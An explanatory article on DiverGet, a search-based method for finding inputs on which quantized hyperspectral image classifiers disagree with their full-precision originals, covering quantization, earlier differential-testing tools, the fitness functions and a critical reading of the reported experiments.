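# DiverGet: testing quantized neural networks against their full-precision originals

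## Why a quantized network is tested against its original

DiverGet is a method for testing neural networks that engineers have compressed to run on small devices. It gives a trained network and its compressed copy the same distorted inputs, and searches for distortions that make their answers differ. Ahmed Haj Yahmed, Houssem Ben Braiek, Foutse Khomh, Sonia Bouzidi and Rania Zaatour introduced it in *DiverGet* (2022), article 193 in volume 27 of the journal *Empirical Software Engineering*, in a special issue on software testing in the machine learning era. Haj Yahmed, Ben Braiek and Khomh are software engineering researchers at Polytechnique Montréal; Bouzidi and Zaatour had published on satellite and aerial images, which the method's experiments use. The team presented the paper in May 2023 at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), in its journal-first track for papers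 already accepted by a journal.

### What rounding does to a network

Each layer of a neural network multiplies learned numbers, called weights, by the previous layer's outputs, called activations. Training usually leaves the weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Quantization compresses the network by replacing them, and often the activations too, with less precise numbers, typically 8-bit integers. The weights then need a quarter of the memory, and many processors handle 8-bit integers much faster. In *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference*, Wu, Judd and colleagues (2020) report a speedup of up to 16 times for the heaviest operations on one generation of Nvidia chips.

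Take a layer whose weights all lie between −1 and 1. An 8-bit scheme can lay 127 evenly spaced steps on each side of zero, so that one step is 1/127, or about 0.0079. For a general range from −α to α, the stored integer *q* and the value ŵ that the device reads back are

$$q = \mathrm{clip}\left(\mathrm{round}\left(\frac{127\,w}{\alpha}\right), -127, 127\right), \qquad \hat{w} = \frac{\alpha\, q}{127}$$

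where "clip" pulls anything beyond the range back to its edge. The weight 0.3 falls at 38.1 steps. The device stores 38 and reads back 38/127, which is about 0.2992. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* prescribes the same range of integers for weights; LiteRT is the current name of TensorFlow Lite, the library with which DiverGet's authors quantized their networks. The scheme has not gone out of date, either: *Resource-Efficient Language Models* (2025) includes it among the methods for today's language models.

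The rounding error on 0.3 is 0.0008. For any weight inside the range, this error is at most half a step, which is 0.0039 here. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) weighs rounding error against clipping error, which affects weights outside the range. Widening the range reduces clipping error but makes each step larger, which increases rounding error.

Errors of this size are harmless for most inputs, but a network adds up many of them. Suppose the last layer scores each class by summing 400 weights times activations, with every activation equal to 1 for simplicity. If the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly up to half a step either way, each has a standard deviation of about 0.0023. The standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of their number, so it is about 0.045 for the score of one class and 0.064 for the gap between two classes. An image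 that scores 9.0 for meadow and 6.0 for bare soil keeps its label, but if the scores are 7.53 and 7.50, their order reverses in roughly one case out of three. Real networks also round their activations and carry errors forward from earlier layers, which this sum ignores, but disagreements between the two models should still cluster where the original was close to a tie.

Engineers quantize networks in two main ways. Post-training quantization (PTQ) converts a trained network without retraining it. The engineer runs sample data through the network to see how large the activations get, sets the ranges accordingly, and rounds the values. Quantization-aware training (QAT) simulates low precision whenever the network computes an answer during training, so the rounding error becomes part of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The step that works out how to adjust each weight is unchanged.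 QAT needs the training data, while PTQ needs little or none, but QAT has a reputation for better accuracy. At 8 bits, the drop in accuracy can be very small in any case. Wu and colleagues kept accuracy within 1% of the 32-bit figure on every network they studied, including some that are notoriously hard to quantize.

### What equal accuracy leaves out

Accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly. Engineers usually judge a quantized model by comparing its accuracy with the original's, but two models can have the same accuracy and still label individual inputs differently.

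A quantized model can match its original's accuracy and still make new errors. In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 images, the full-precision model labels 9,500 correctly. The quantized model gets 120 of those wrong but correctly labels 120 others that the original got wrong. On another 40 images, both models are wrong but choose different labels. Both score 95.0% because the new errors and the corrections cancel out, yet the models disagree on 280 images.

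In this example, as many changes help as hurt, so a disagreement is not necessarily a loss. But people's confidence in the original does not carry over to those 280 images. A developer who spent months checking the original's behavior on difficult cases would have to check some of them again.

Counting disagreements on the test set solves part of this problem, but it misses disagreements on inputs that the test set lacks. Haj Yahmed and colleagues stress that labeled samples are expensive in many fields and require experts to label, so test sets stay small and may represent the possible inputs badly. Two models can then behave alike on the test data but differ once the device is in use.

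### Testing without the right answers

More test inputs would help, but somebody would have to supply the right answer for each. Software testers call a source of right answers an oracle, and many programs have no practical one. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) gave the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a graph. In a large graph, it is very hard to confirm that a path is the shortest. But if the connections run both ways, the distance from *a* to *c* must equal the distance from *c* to *a*. The paper showed that the reversed query, together with queries about parts of the path, could expose a fault deliberately placed in such a program.

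A rule of this kind, called a metamorphic relation, specifies how outputs should relate when the input changes in a known way. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019) explain the idea in *DeepEvolution* with a shorter example, the sine function. Since sin *x* = sin(π − *x*), a sine program contains a mistake if its results for 1 and π − 1 differ by more than rounding error. The tester can detect this without knowing the sine of 1. However, a program that returned zero for every *x* would also pass, so passing the check does not show that a program is correct.

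A quantized model should agree with its full-precision original on a distorted image as long as the image's content is still recognizable. The test checks for this agreement, so nobody has to label the distorted image. It still passes when both models make the same mistake.

If disagreements between the models are rare, most randomly chosen distortions will fail to reveal one. Search-based software testing, an idea that dates from 1976, treats finding disagreements as an optimization problem. The tester writes a fitness function that scores how promising a candidate input is, and an algorithm adjusts a population of candidates over many rounds to improve the score. Particle swarm optimization (PSO) shifts every candidate a little in each round, guided by the best positions so far. A genetic algorithm (GA) combines the fittest candidates into new ones and adds random mutations. Neither guarantees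 the best possible score, but the tester doesn't need it, because any valid input on which the models disagree is useful.

Haj Yahmed and colleagues applied these ideas to hyperspectral images. A hyperspectral image records a hundred or more narrow bands of wavelengths for each pixel, compared with three bands in an ordinary color photograph. The pattern across the bands helps distinguish one kind of ground cover from another. Classifiers work on patches, which are small blocks cut from the image. Each patch is a three-dimensional array of numbers, with two dimensions for position and one for wavelength, and the network assigns it a class such as a type of crop.

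DiverGet focuses on hyperspectral remote sensing for practical reasons. Remote sensing increasingly runs on devices such as drones, where memory and battery power are limited and there may be no connection to a server. Labels are scarce, and the images pick up natural distortions from the atmosphere and sensor defects, so a tester can imitate damage that really occurs. The paper also reports that DiffChaser, an existing tool for finding disagreements, performed poorly on hyperspectral classifiers, and that this prompted the design of DiverGet. These are good reasons, but they also describe a field in which a tool built around realistic distortions should do well, and they don't show how far the results carry over to other kinds of data.

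### Earlier tools

TensorFuzz (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) was the first tool to search for such disagreements. It adapted coverage-guided fuzzing, which mutates inputs at random and keeps those that drive the software into a new state. For a neural network, it counted a state as new if its activations were far enough from all those seen before. Odena and Goodfellow trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and reduced its weights and activations from 32 to 16 bits. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer then added noise to test images, changing no pixel value by more than 0.4, and produced disagreements for 70% of the images it tried. Random search with the same number of mutations found none.

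This is still the clearest demonstration that perfect agreement on a test set is weak evidence of agreement on nearby inputs. However, the test allowed a lot of noise. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.4 is a large change. A fuzzer also selected the noise, so it differs from the noise a camera produces.

In *DeepHunter*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018) widened the range of mutations to eight, including blur, brightness and rotation. They generated tests against the original network for 24 hours at a time, then ran them on copies with 1%, 50% or all of the weights reduced to 16 bits. The starting images had revealed no differences, but the generated ones did in nearly every setting, from a few dozen for small digit classifiers to tens of thousands for ResNet-50, a large image classifier. More rounding did not always produce more disagreements. With one way of guiding the fuzzer,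 the smallest network showed an average of 43 when half the weights were reduced and 36 when all of them were. They suggest that rounding errors sometimes cancel each other. The version of *DeepHunter* for a 2019 testing conference (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports four times as many quantization defects as TensorFuzz found on MobileNet, a network for mobile devices.

DeepEvolution, DiverGet's direct predecessor, was developed by Ben Braiek and Khomh, who later co-wrote DiverGet. It searched among transformations rather than images. Each candidate was a list of settings, such as a rotation angle or a contrast factor, and the fitness function rewarded candidates that activated neurons earlier inputs had left inactive. Starting from samples of 50 and 100 images, the PSO version found 42 and 86 difference-inducing inputs, meaning inputs to which the 32-bit and 16-bit models gave different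 answers. TensorFuzz found 8 and 17 with the same number of generated tests. The six other search algorithms they tried also beat TensorFuzz. But TensorFuzz only adds noise, whereas DeepEvolution can also rotate, shift and blur images, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the search and how much from the richer distortions.

In *DiffChaser*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2019) reasoned that a network and its quantized copy draw almost the same boundaries between classes, so the two can disagree only near a boundary. DiffChaser therefore searches for inputs whose two highest class scores are nearly tied, using the difference between those scores as the fitness function to minimize. The candidates are whole images with added noise. A genetic algorithm swaps pixels between them and mutates pixels at random, with a cap on how much any pixel may differ from the original.

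On its own benchmarks with 8-bit quantization in TensorFlow Lite, *DiffChaser* found disagreements for 98% to 100% of the starting images, depending on the network. In a separate comparison on 16-bit models, TensorFuzz had a success rate of at most 2% on two networks that classify digits, compared with 70% in its own paper. This gap suggests that such success rates depend heavily on the set-up and the time limit.

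In the same paper, the researchers also converted networks to each phone format without quantizing them. With TensorFlow Lite, the search found disagreements starting from 4% to 18% of the images after conversion alone. With CoreML, Apple's equivalent, the range was 85% to 100%, and 8-bit quantization raised it only to between 90% and 100%. A thorough search will apparently find some disagreement between almost any two versions of a network, even when they differ only because of software or hardware. A success rate near 100% therefore cannot show which version is the more faithful copy.

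Haj Yahmed and colleagues argue that DiffChaser had confirmed that disagreements exist, which was inevitable, but that no earlier study had measured what share of the generated tests produced a disagreement and compared that share between quantization techniques. They add that the tools before DiffChaser had been tried only on simple, hand-made models with quantized weights. That is slightly unfair to TensorFuzz, which also rounded the activations, and the DeepHunter and DiffChaser papers do compare different degrees of quantization. None of the four, however, compares PTQ with QAT. DiverGet is designed to measure how often each departs from the original under realistic distortions, which an engineer choosing between them needs to know.

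## How DiverGet searches for disagreements

A hypothetical patch of meadow, 11 pixels wide and 11 high with 100 wavelength bands, consists of 12,100 numbers, and the full-precision model labels it correctly. DiverGet produces a few hundred distorted versions of the patch, runs both the full-precision and quantized models on each one, and stores the distortions for which their labels differ. These steps follow the method that Haj Yahmed and colleagues describe.

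### Distortions that a sensor could produce

Some of DiverGet's distortions change a pixel's recorded brightness, and others change the geometry of the patch. Haj Yahmed and colleagues discuss the causes of these distortions only in general terms, so the last column of the table below gives typical ones.

| Distortion | Effect on the patch | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous drop-out | All pixels in a line, column or region take the highest or lowest value in the patch | A detector fails or saturates |
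| Discontinuous drop-out | Only some pixels in the line, column or region do so | A detector works intermittently |
| Striping | A line or column shifts to a different average and spread | Neighboring detectors have slightly different calibrations |
| Lost bands | The average of the two adjacent bands replaces a band | Water vapor absorbs that wavelength |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Scattered pixels take the highest or lowest value | Single detector elements saturate or die |
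| Gaussian noise | Random amounts, drawn from a bell curve, shift the values of some pixels | The sensor's electronics add noise |
| Rotation | The patch turns around its central pixel | The aircraft changes its heading |
| Zoom | The patch grows or shrinks around its central pixel | The aircraft changes its height |

Two specialists in hyperspectral imaging helped design these distortions and confirmed the final versions. One had worked on remote sensing images since 1994 and the other since 2015. They were apparently two of the paper's co-authors, Bouzidi and Zaatour, whose publications are cited as the specialists' work. One of their guidelines was that brightness faults should follow lines or columns, because the sensors collect data that way. The team did not apply this rule strictly, since the list also includes dropped regions and scattered pixels.

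Each distortion also needs limits, because a range that is too wide produces mostly meaningless images and one that is too narrow hardly changes the original patch. The team started with the full range of each setting and narrowed it when the distorted patches strayed too far from their originals. A random draw or the search algorithm then picks a value within the final range, without accounting for how often a fault of that strength occurs in flight.

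### Searching over distortions instead of pixels

A transformation vector describes everything DiverGet does to a patch. It contains an on/off switch for each distortion, the coordinates of the affected pixels, and settings such as an angle or a noise level. The entries for rotation are a switch, the position of the central pixel and the angle. One vector for the meadow patch might rotate it by 10 degrees, drop column 6 and leave every other distortion off. A decoder builds the distorted patch from the vector.

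This makes the search much smaller. DiffChaser can change each of the 12,100 values separately, up to a fixed limit, whereas DiverGet adjusts a far shorter list of transformation parameters. It is also easier to keep the results sensible, because an engineer can decide how far a patch may rotate without having to list every valid neighbor of an image, which would be impossible.

DiverGet can find only disagreements that its listed distortions can produce. It could therefore miss a faint, carefully arranged pattern of noise that makes the two models disagree. DiffChaser can search for such noise but can miss disagreements caused by rotation, because even a modest rotation can change some pixels by more than its limit allows.

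Storing vectors takes less space than storing images, and a developer can rebuild the images later, for example to repair the quantized model. The vectors may also help explain the disagreements, since simple statistics show which distortions cause the most. Both uses require each vector to produce the same patch every time. Ben Braiek (2022) explicitly requires this in *Debugging and Testing Deep Learning Software Systems*, the doctoral thesis that extends DeepEvolution to sound and text, because the search also needs stable scores. DiverGet's Gaussian noise is random, so a stored vector reproduces its patch exactly only if the software also repeats the same random draw.

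### What counts as a disagreement

Let *x* be the undistorted patch and *y* its correct label. *T* is the distortion, *m*ₒ the original model and *m*_q the quantized one. Equation (1) of the paper requires that

$$m_o(T(x)) = m_q(T(x)) \quad \text{and} \quad m_o(x) = y$$

The first condition is the test itself. The second limits the experiments to starting patches that the original network classifies correctly, so DiverGet needs the correct label for each of them.

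The equation does not consider which model is right about the distorted patch. If the original now labels the meadow as bare soil while the quantized model still labels it correctly, DiverGet records a disagreement, just as it would if the quantized model had made the mistake.

This is a little odd. Haj Yahmed and colleagues dismiss maliciously designed inputs partly because the original model would often get them wrong too, so a disagreement would reveal little about what quantization changed. The same reasoning applies to any distorted patch that the original mislabels. DiverGet could use a stricter test without extra labels. If the distortions preserve the class, *y* is still the right answer, so it could count only the patches that the original still labels *y* and the quantized model does not. DRfuzz, a later tool for comparing successive versions of a model, looks for errors of this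 kind.

When two models disagree, either one may be right, or both may be wrong. In *DiffGAN*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) generated images on which two classifiers disagreed and paid a company to label them. Across four pairs of digit classifiers, both models were wrong on 10% to 14% of the valid images, and the model that was right less often was the only correct one on 12% to 30%. DiverGet's counts mix the same three cases, though the proportions may be quite different for a quantized copy because the *DiffGAN* pairs were separately developed models.

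Equation (1) also leaves out the quantized model's output on the undistorted patch. If the two models already disagree on that patch, almost any mild distortion of it will count as difference-inducing, even though the distortion did not cause the disagreement.

### The 20-decibel filter

Several distortions together can ruin a patch even when each is mild. DiverGet therefore compares every distorted patch with its original by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) and rejects it below 20 decibels (dB). The standard definition is

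$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}\right)$$

where MAX is the largest possible value and MSE is the average squared difference between the two patches. At 20 dB, the MSE is one hundredth of MAX², so the typical error (the square root of the MSE) is 10% of the maximum.

Suppose one of the meadow patch's 11 columns drops to zero and nothing else changes. If the values in that column were 30% of the maximum, the MSE is 0.3²/11, or about 0.0082 of MAX². This gives 20.9 dB, and the patch passes. If they were 40% of the maximum, the result is 18.4 dB and the patch fails. The same broken detector is acceptable over dark ground but not over bright ground, even though the meadow is equally recognizable in both cases.

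Classifiers of this kind usually predict the land cover at the central pixel of a patch and use the surrounding pixels as context. If the middle column is dropped, the central pixel is lost and the classifier has to rely on the context. That context is still enough to identify the land cover inside a large meadow but may not be at the edge of a field, and the patch passes the filter in both cases.

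A limit on pixel error therefore cannot guarantee that the class is unchanged. A 10% error in the same direction across many bands might exceed the difference between two similar crops. The filter can also be too strict, because rotating a patch with sharp contrasts moves bright pixels onto dark ones and lowers the PSNR, even though the ground cover is the same.

Haj Yahmed and colleagues support the threshold with their experts' recommendation and a study of sending compressed images over wireless channels, where 20 to 25 dB is an acceptable loss of quality. Lossy compression of ordinary 8-bit images typically achieves 30 to 50 dB, so 20 dB is a lenient standard. It also concerns how an image looks rather than which class a classifier should assign it. The experts approved the distortions, their ranges and the threshold, but the paper does not describe anyone checking the class of individual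 distorted patches. For photographs, Ben Braiek replaces PSNR with the structural similarity index, which compares brightness, contrast and structure, and requires a score of at least 0.8 out of 1. This probably matches what people see better, but it still measures resemblance rather than whether the correct class has stayed the same.

The filter removes badly damaged patches, but some of the remaining patches will be ambiguous. The team considers disagreements on ambiguous inputs less interesting, because lower precision will naturally change some answers there.

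### Two scores to guide the search

DiverGet scores every distorted patch with one of two fitness functions, because a yes-or-no test would not show which distortion came closest to causing a disagreement.

The first compares the models' output probabilities. The last step of each network, called softmax, turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. If *Q* and *R* are the two models' probabilities for the same patch, the score is their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

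$$J(Q,R) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i R_i \ln\frac{R_i}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{Q_i + R_i}{2}$$

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Swapping the models makes no difference.

However, the two models' probabilities can differ without changing the label. Suppose there are two classes, meadow and bare soil. On one distorted patch, the original gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, and the quantized model gives 0.45 and 0.55. The models disagree on the label, but the divergence is only about 0.005. On another patch, the original gives 0.95 and 0.05, and the quantized model gives 0.60 and 0.40. Both choose meadow, yet the divergence is about 0.097, almost 20 times as high. A search that favors higher divergence will therefore rank the second patch above the first.

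The score is therefore only a proxy for disagreement, and a poor one near a tie, where disagreements should be most common. With two classes, however, models that agree cannot have a divergence above about 0.216, so any input with a higher score must be a disagreement. With more classes, the limit is higher.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues noticed the same weakness in the Euclidean distance between the probabilities and fixed it by adding 1 whenever the labels differ. That distance is always below 1 when the models agree, so every disagreement then ranks above every agreement. The same change would work for DiverGet, which lets users supply their own fitness function. Haj Yahmed and colleagues also suggest a fitness function based on the gap between the two highest probabilities, the quantity that DiffChaser minimizes.

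The divergence is at most ln 2, about 0.693, because the formula uses natural logarithms. The preprint gives the maximum as 1, which would be correct for logarithms to base 2, and Ben Braiek repeats the slip in the thesis. It doesn't affect the search, since changing the base multiplies every score by the same number.

The second fitness function looks inside the networks. For each neuron, DiverGet takes the range of activations seen during training and divides it into *k* equal sections. When a model processes a patch, each activation falls into one of these sections, as long as it stays within the training range. The set of all sections reached is the model's signature for that patch. With *S*ₒ and *S*_q as the signatures of the original and quantized models, the score is the negative of their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared sections divided by the number of sections that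 appear in either signature:

$$f^{cov} = -\frac{|S_o \cap S_q|}{|S_o| + |S_q| - |S_o \cap S_q|}$$

The preprint has a plus sign where the last minus sign should be. If each of 1,000 neurons reaches one section in each model, and 900 reach the same section in both, the correct similarity is 900/1,100, or 0.82, while the printed formula gives 900/2,900, or 0.31. A correct similarity of *s* becomes *s*/(1 + 2*s*), which rises whenever *s* does, so the error doesn't change the ranking of candidates for a single patch. It could change the ranking when DiverGet averages the score over several patches.

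The second score is meant to make the test inputs more diverse. A search that rewards only the gap between outputs may keep returning slight variations of one weakness, a problem known as mode collapse. Earlier work had linked wider neuron coverage to more varied test inputs, and Haj Yahmed and colleagues hoped for the same effect here. They acknowledged that different activations need not lead to different labels, and they expected searches using the divergence score to find more disagreements than those using the coverage score, which happened in their experiments.

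### One run of the search

Algorithm 1 in the paper combines these parts. For a single patch, it works as follows:

1. Create a population of random transformation vectors.
2. Apply each vector to the patch and run both models on the results.
3. Calculate the chosen score for every distorted patch.
4. Set aside the patches below 20 dB. Among the rest, store the vector of each patch on which the models disagree.
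5. Use the scores to create the next population, and go back to step 2.

The run ends after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the scores or the number of disagreements stop changing. The comparison with DiffChaser uses 10 vectors and 25 rounds, so DiverGet tests 250 distorted versions of the meadow patch.

DiverGet keeps every valid candidate that produces a disagreement. This takes almost no extra computation, because the models have already calculated their outputs for the score. But two vectors that differ by a fraction of a degree of rotation count as two difference-inducing inputs, so a high count may come from many separate weaknesses or from one that the search found many times.

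Step 5 also uses the scores of rejected patches. A ruined patch with a large divergence cannot enter the results, but it can still pull the population towards more ruined patches. Ben Braiek avoids this in DeepEvolution by multiplying the divergence by a validity score. The DiverGet preprint includes no such factor, but its software may, because the searched candidates in its experiments passed the filter far more often than random ones, which the printed scores don't explain.

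The two search algorithms differ in how they create the next population. In PSO, each vector *t* has a velocity *v*. The standard update is

$$v \leftarrow \omega v + c_1 r_1 (b - t) + c_2 r_2 (g - t), \qquad t \leftarrow t + v$$

where *b* is the best position this vector has had, *g* is the best position any vector has had, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1. The constants ω, *c*₁ and *c*₂ determine how strongly a vector keeps its course, returns to its own best position or follows the group. If the best vector so far rotates the meadow by 12 degrees, one that rotates it by 4 degrees will tend to drift upwards and try angles in between.

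In Ben Braiek's version of GA for DeepEvolution, each entry of a child vector by default comes at random from one of two high-scoring parents. A child could inherit its rotation from one parent and its dropped column from the other.

Ben Braiek and Khomh wanted new candidates to differ clearly from their parents but also to score well, and these aims conflict. GA concentrates on combinations that already work, while PSO keeps every vector moving, so it tends to explore more. GA's mutations also produced more patches that failed the filter, which is one reason Haj Yahmed and colleagues prefer PSO.

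DiverGet can also search with a batch of patches instead of one, applying each vector to all of them and averaging their scores. This takes less time per patch, but a distortion that works very well on the meadow patch may score badly on average and disappear from the population. Single-patch mode is slower but more focused, and the team chose it for the comparison with DiffChaser.

### How much access the method needs

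Aghababaeyan and colleagues classify DiverGet as a white-box method, which means it needs access to a model's internal workings. They object that developers often lack this access, especially when another company owns the model. They also object that comparing neurons assumes the two models have similar structures, and add that TensorFlow Lite typically provides only a model's final output. This last point is a practical concern because DiverGet's experiments used TensorFlow Lite.

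The objection holds for the coverage score, which needs the activations of both networks, a way to match their neurons, and the ranges from training. It is fairly safe to assume that a network and its quantized copy have similar structure, but the assumption fails for two networks of different designs, the main focus of *DiffGAN*. Access is harder to get but evidently possible, since Haj Yahmed and colleagues report coverage results for their quantized models.

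The divergence score uses only the output probabilities, as does DiffGAN's fitness function. DiffGAN's developers call their tool black-box, meaning that it works from inputs and outputs alone. By that standard, DiverGet is also black-box when it uses the divergence score. The two scores are alternatives, so a developer without access to the activations can leave out the coverage score.

DiffGAN's developers also criticize black-box tools such as DiffChaser for only modifying existing images, which means they cannot introduce features that those images lack. This criticism applies to DiverGet whichever score it uses. DiffGAN instead searches among images produced by a generative network, so it can test the models on new features. But these images come without labels, and the developers had to pay for labels to learn which model was right. DiverGet's distorted images start with a known class,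 such as meadow, although the 20 dB filter cannot ensure that they still belong to it.

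## Controlled experiments on hyperspectral image classifiers

Haj Yahmed and colleagues tested DiverGet on two public hyperspectral scenes. Pavia University is an urban scene with nine land-cover classes, measuring 610 by 340 pixels with 103 wavelength bands. Salinas is a farmland scene with 16 vegetation classes, measuring 512 by 217 pixels with 204 bands. Each scene is a single image, which the team cut into tens of thousands of overlapping patches.

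Two existing networks classified the patches. SSRN, the Spectral–Spatial Residual Network, has separate blocks for patterns across wavelengths and patterns across neighboring pixels. HybridSN, the Hybrid Spectral Convolutional Neural Network, combines three-dimensional filters, which cover wavelength and position together, with two-dimensional ones. The team used TensorFlow Lite to make two 8-bit copies of each network, one by PTQ and one by QAT. Over two scenes, that gives eight pairs of an original and a quantized copy.

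The original networks have published accuracies between 99.79% and 100% on these scenes. The paper doesn't report accuracy for the quantized copies. This is a gap, because readers can't check whether the copies were also accurate.

The experiments measure three rates. Suppose DiverGet makes 250 distorted versions of a patch, 180 pass the 20 dB filter, and the models disagree on 50 of those. The validation rate is 180/250, or 72%, and the divergence rate is 50/250, or 20%. The success rate is the percentage of original patches with at least one disagreement, so this patch counts as a success, as it would with only one disagreement.

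The comparison with random sampling used 800 patches in 10 runs, and the other main experiments used 8,000 patches in 50 runs. The team reports medians over the runs and tests the differences with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired runs differ consistently in one direction. It also reports an effect size, which is roughly the chance that a run of one method beats a run of the other, so 0.5 means no difference. Most of the effects are large. Ten pairs of runs cannot give a p-value below 1/1,024, or about 0.001, yet the paper reports one below 0.00033 for the ten-run comparison, so the team presumably pooled several configurations. These tests show only that the results would probably repeat with new random draws from the same scenes and networks.

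### Search against random distortion

The random sampler applied DiverGet's distortions with random settings and no search. It still found disagreements that the undistorted test data did not reveal. For three of the eight pairs, the undistorted data produced no disagreements, while random distortion produced between 110 and 133.

The other counts are harder to interpret. For SSRN on Pavia with PTQ, the models disagreed 136 times on undistorted data and 1,609 times on randomly distorted data, but the paper doesn't give the number of inputs behind either figure. The disagreement rate before distortion is 17% if the 136 came from the 800 sampled patches, or 0.4% if they came from all 34,214 test patches.

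The search did far better than random sampling on the published rates. In the table below, the search figures are averages of PSO and GA. The team did not report the last two columns, which are calculated by dividing its median divergence rate by its median validation rate to estimate what share of valid inputs produced a disagreement.

| Models | Validation rate, random → search | Divergence rate, random → search | Disagreements per valid input, random → search |
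|---|---|---|---|
| SSRN, Pavia, PTQ | 3.75% → 75.82% | 1.07% → 24.05% | 29% → 32% |
| SSRN, Pavia, QAT | 3.89% → 70.28% | 0.48% → 15.68% | 12% → 22% |
| SSRN, Salinas, PTQ | 3.38% → 70.43% | 0.03% → 5.05% | 1% → 7% |
| SSRN, Salinas, QAT | 3.45% → 70.72% | 0.33% → 18.27% | 10% → 26% |
| HybridSN, Pavia, PTQ | 3.66% → 67.77% | 0.08% → 8.43% | 2% → 12% |
| HybridSN, Pavia, QAT | 3.84% → 67.52% | 0.43% → 10.92% | 11% → 16% |
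| HybridSN, Salinas, PTQ | 2.90% → 67.56% | 0.02% → 3.07% | 1% → 5% |
| HybridSN, Salinas, QAT | 2.85% → 68.18% | 0.25% → 9.96% | 9% → 15% |

For the first pair, the search raised the divergence rate more than twentyfold, but a valid input was only slightly more likely to produce a disagreement. Nearly all of the gain came from generating more valid inputs, and the printed algorithm doesn't explain that increase. Across the eight pairs, the search multiplied the share of inputs that were valid by 18 to 24, and the share of valid inputs that produced a disagreement by 1.1 to about 8. The figure of 8 is rough because it rests on medians as small as 0.02%, and a ratio of two medians isn't the same as the median of the ratios.

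The calculation also assumes that the divergence rate is a share of all generated inputs, which is how the paper defines it for the experiments, though elsewhere it describes the rate as a share of the tests passed. The counts fit the first definition better. If random sampling made 250 versions of each of the 800 patches, 1,609 disagreements would be 0.8% of all inputs and about 21% of the valid ones, and the reported median of 1.07% is much closer to the first figure.

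The source of the gain matters because the filter can check validity without running either network. A random sampler could therefore discard invalid patches first and use all its model runs on valid ones. At a validation rate of 3.75%, it would have to generate about 6,700 distorted patches to get 250 valid ones, but this would be much less work than running two networks on all of them. The search would still outperform that sampler, but only slightly on some pairs.

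### More disagreements or more varied ones

The two fitness functions showed the expected trade-off. Averaged over both networks and both search algorithms, the divergence score led to higher divergence rates than the coverage score in every setting. With PTQ, for example, the rates were 22.47% against 9.57% on Pavia and 8.18% against 0.99% on Salinas. Validation rates differed by less than four percentage points, so this difference, unlike the one with random sampling, reflects how often valid inputs produced divergences.

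To measure variety, the team took more than 10,000 transformation vectors from each kind of search and calculated the distances between them, then repeated this to give three runs in total. The average distance was 572 with the divergence score and 602 with the coverage score, an increase of about 5%. The smallest distance was zero with both, so some vectors were apparently exact duplicates. The distances combine settings with different units, such as pixel positions and angles, and a large distance need not mean that the distorted patches look different. The coverage score seems to add a little variety, but searches using it found far fewer disagreements, a drop of between about half and seven-eighths.

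An engineer may not have to choose between the two aims. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents DFLARE, a tool whose score combines them. The score rises with the gap between the models' highest probabilities, and it gets a bonus when the pair of outputs is unlike any seen before. DFLARE found a disagreement for every starting image on all 21 compressed classifiers tested. Without the bonus, the average success rate fell to 83%, and the rate on two small digit classifiers fell to about 40%. DiverGet's users could try a similar combination, but the published experiments only compare the two scores.

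### Whether PSO is better than GA

Haj Yahmed and colleagues' own figures do not support their conclusion that PSO is the better search algorithm "in terms of the size/ratio of its uncovered difference-inducing inputs". Averaged over networks and scores, GA's divergence rate is higher than PSO's in three of the four combinations of scene and quantization method. On Salinas with QAT, for example, it is 16.64% against 11.32%. PSO is ahead only on Pavia with PTQ, by 16.28% to 15.76%, and that difference is not statistically significant.

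PSO's advantage over GA is in the success rate, the share of patches for which a search finds at least one disagreement. In the runs for the comparison with DiffChaser, where PSO and GA used only the divergence score, PSO's success rate averaged 40.98% and GA's 27.27%, and PSO led on all eight pairs. GA's average divergence rate in the same runs was higher, at 20.40% against 14.59% for PSO. GA thus found fewer vulnerable patches but many more disagreements on each, which fits the team's explanation that GA exploits good candidates while PSO keeps exploring.

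The ranking also depends on the fitness function. The coverage results for each algorithm follow from the published averages over both scores and the separate figures for the divergence score. With the coverage score, PSO has the higher divergence rate in all four combinations, though its average is only 7.6%, against 6.3% for GA. GA therefore leads on this measure only with the divergence score, and most of that lead comes from SSRN.

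GA's figures are also hard to reconcile. For HybridSN on Salinas with PTQ, GA succeeded on 5.63% of patches, yet 5.32% of all its inputs produced a valid disagreement. Almost 95% of the distorted versions of those patches must then have passed the filter and made the models disagree, although only about 59% of GA's inputs on Salinas with PTQ passed the filter. Those patches may have tolerated distortion unusually well, or the search may have stopped early on the other patches, which would reduce the total number of inputs. The undistorted data for this pair contained no disagreements, so the original model was probably so close to a tie on these patches that almost any distortion caused a disagreement.

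PSO is the better choice for an engineer who wants to know how many patches are at risk. It also produced more valid inputs, with a validation rate of about 80% against 60% for GA. An engineer who wants a large set of disagreements for repairing a model might prefer GA, if many near-copies are acceptable.

### The comparison with DiffChaser

DiffChaser and DiverGet each had a budget of 250 inputs per patch. The table gives the results, with the averages for each network calculated from the printed medians. The times are how long each tool took per patch to find a first disagreement or stop without finding one.

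| | DiffChaser | DiverGet with PSO | DiverGet with GA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all pairs | 11.25% | 40.98% | 27.27% |
| Success rate, SSRN | 21.6% | 59.9% | 40.2% |
| Success rate, HybridSN | 0.9% | 22.0% | 14.4% |
| Divergence rate, all pairs | 2.78% | 14.59% | 20.40% |
| Time, SSRN | 7 s | 36 s | 66 s |
| Time, HybridSN | 14 s | 7 s | 11 s |

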